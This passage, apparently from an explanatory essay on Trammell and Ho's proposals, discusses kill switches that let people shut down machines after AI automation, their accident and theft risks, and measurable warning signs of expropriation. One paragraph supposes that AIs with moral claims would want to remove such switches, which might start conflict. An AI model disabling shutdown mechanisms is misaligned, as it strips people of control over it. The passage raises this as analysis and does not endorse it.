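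But such an arrangement lasts only while the owners expect one another to enforce it. They could renegotiate, or some shock could change their expectations, and the people receiving the money would have no say. Trammell and Ho therefore understand why people would want a stronger guarantee. They describe an argument like Kulveit and colleagues' that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because industry needed workers who could organise and strike. If people no longer work, the ability to switch off machines could give them the bargaining power that strikes once did.

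The state could also pay people cash and let them buy shares or a family farm if they wanted security. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might provide capital directly instead. People may save too little because they're used to living on wages and trusting the state. Widespread ownership may protect everyone by making it harder for a few owners of autonomous drones to dominate the rest. And a large fund may get better investments than individuals, including stakes in private companies.

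### What could go wrong with kill switches

Trammell and Ho warn that devices for destroying critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if they were badly designed. Thieves could steal the codes, and one angry owner could cut off a hospital's power. The risk grows when many owners can each shut down the same equipment. If 20,000 people own a power station and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of stopping it by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year is about 86 per cent. Requiring a majority of owners to agree would prevent most accidents, but anyone who could persuade or bribe a majority would then control the station.

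A switch that destroys equipment is also a poor defence against gradual expropriation. If a machine earns its owner 5 units a year and a new tax takes 0.1 units, destroying the machine would cost the owner far more than the tax. Stopping it for a week would cost only about 0.1 units, which makes a temporary shutdown a more believable threat, especially if millions of owners act together. But a legislature could ban such shutdowns, as governments have banned strikes. The switch would then protect owners only if they were willing to break the law and nobody had secretly disabled it.

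If some AIs had moral claims of their own, a switch that destroyed their hardware could also kill them. AIs that knew this would have a strong reason to remove the switches, and doing so might start the conflict the switches were meant to prevent.

### Warning signs that people can measure

People need to notice that a protection is failing while they can still act. Changes to amendment rules and limits on moving property deserve attention even before anyone loses money, because they remove the means of resisting a later loss.

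The useful figures for constitutional amendments are the share of votes needed, the time between a bill and the final vote, and how many kinds of law judges may review. Hungary's government needed three weeks to override its Constitutional Court the first time and three days the second. If a country that once required two-thirds of each house and a year's delay began allowing amendments by simple majority within a week, that would be a clear warning sign.

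Exit can be measured by how much of their wealth people could lawfully move abroad within a month. In the example holding, this might be the shares, bonds and deposits, which total 60 units. Capital controls could reduce this to zero without changing any prices. It also matters whether other countries would protect the property once it arrived, so a fall in the number of independent courts that accept claims over such property would be a bad sign.

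Someone should calculate the real after-tax return separately for different households, because an average can hide some households' losses. Suppose shares return 4 per cent, land and housing 1 per cent, bonds and deposits −3 per cent and pension claims −2 per cent. The example holding gains 1.1 per cent a year, but a household with half its wealth in a house and half in deposits loses 1 per cent. Losses for ten years in a row would be a clear warning, though a loss in a single year means little.

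The calculation needs an index of the prices of what people buy, compiled by statisticians whom the government can't fire for publishing an unwelcome figure. If the official index repeatedly rises more slowly than independent measures of food, rent and household energy prices, people should find out why. A change of method is more worrying if it saves the government money and the government refuses to compensate the people who lose from it.

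Analysts could divide people's share of the total tax bill by their share of total wealth. In the earlier example, people own a tenth of all property. They pay a tenth of a uniform tax, which gives a ratio of 1, and all of a tax that exempts machines, which gives a ratio of 10. For regulations, analysts would need a similar estimate of how much value the rules remove from each group's property. A high ratio can have a good explanation, such as a tax that pays for people's own health care, so the estimate should also count what people get back.
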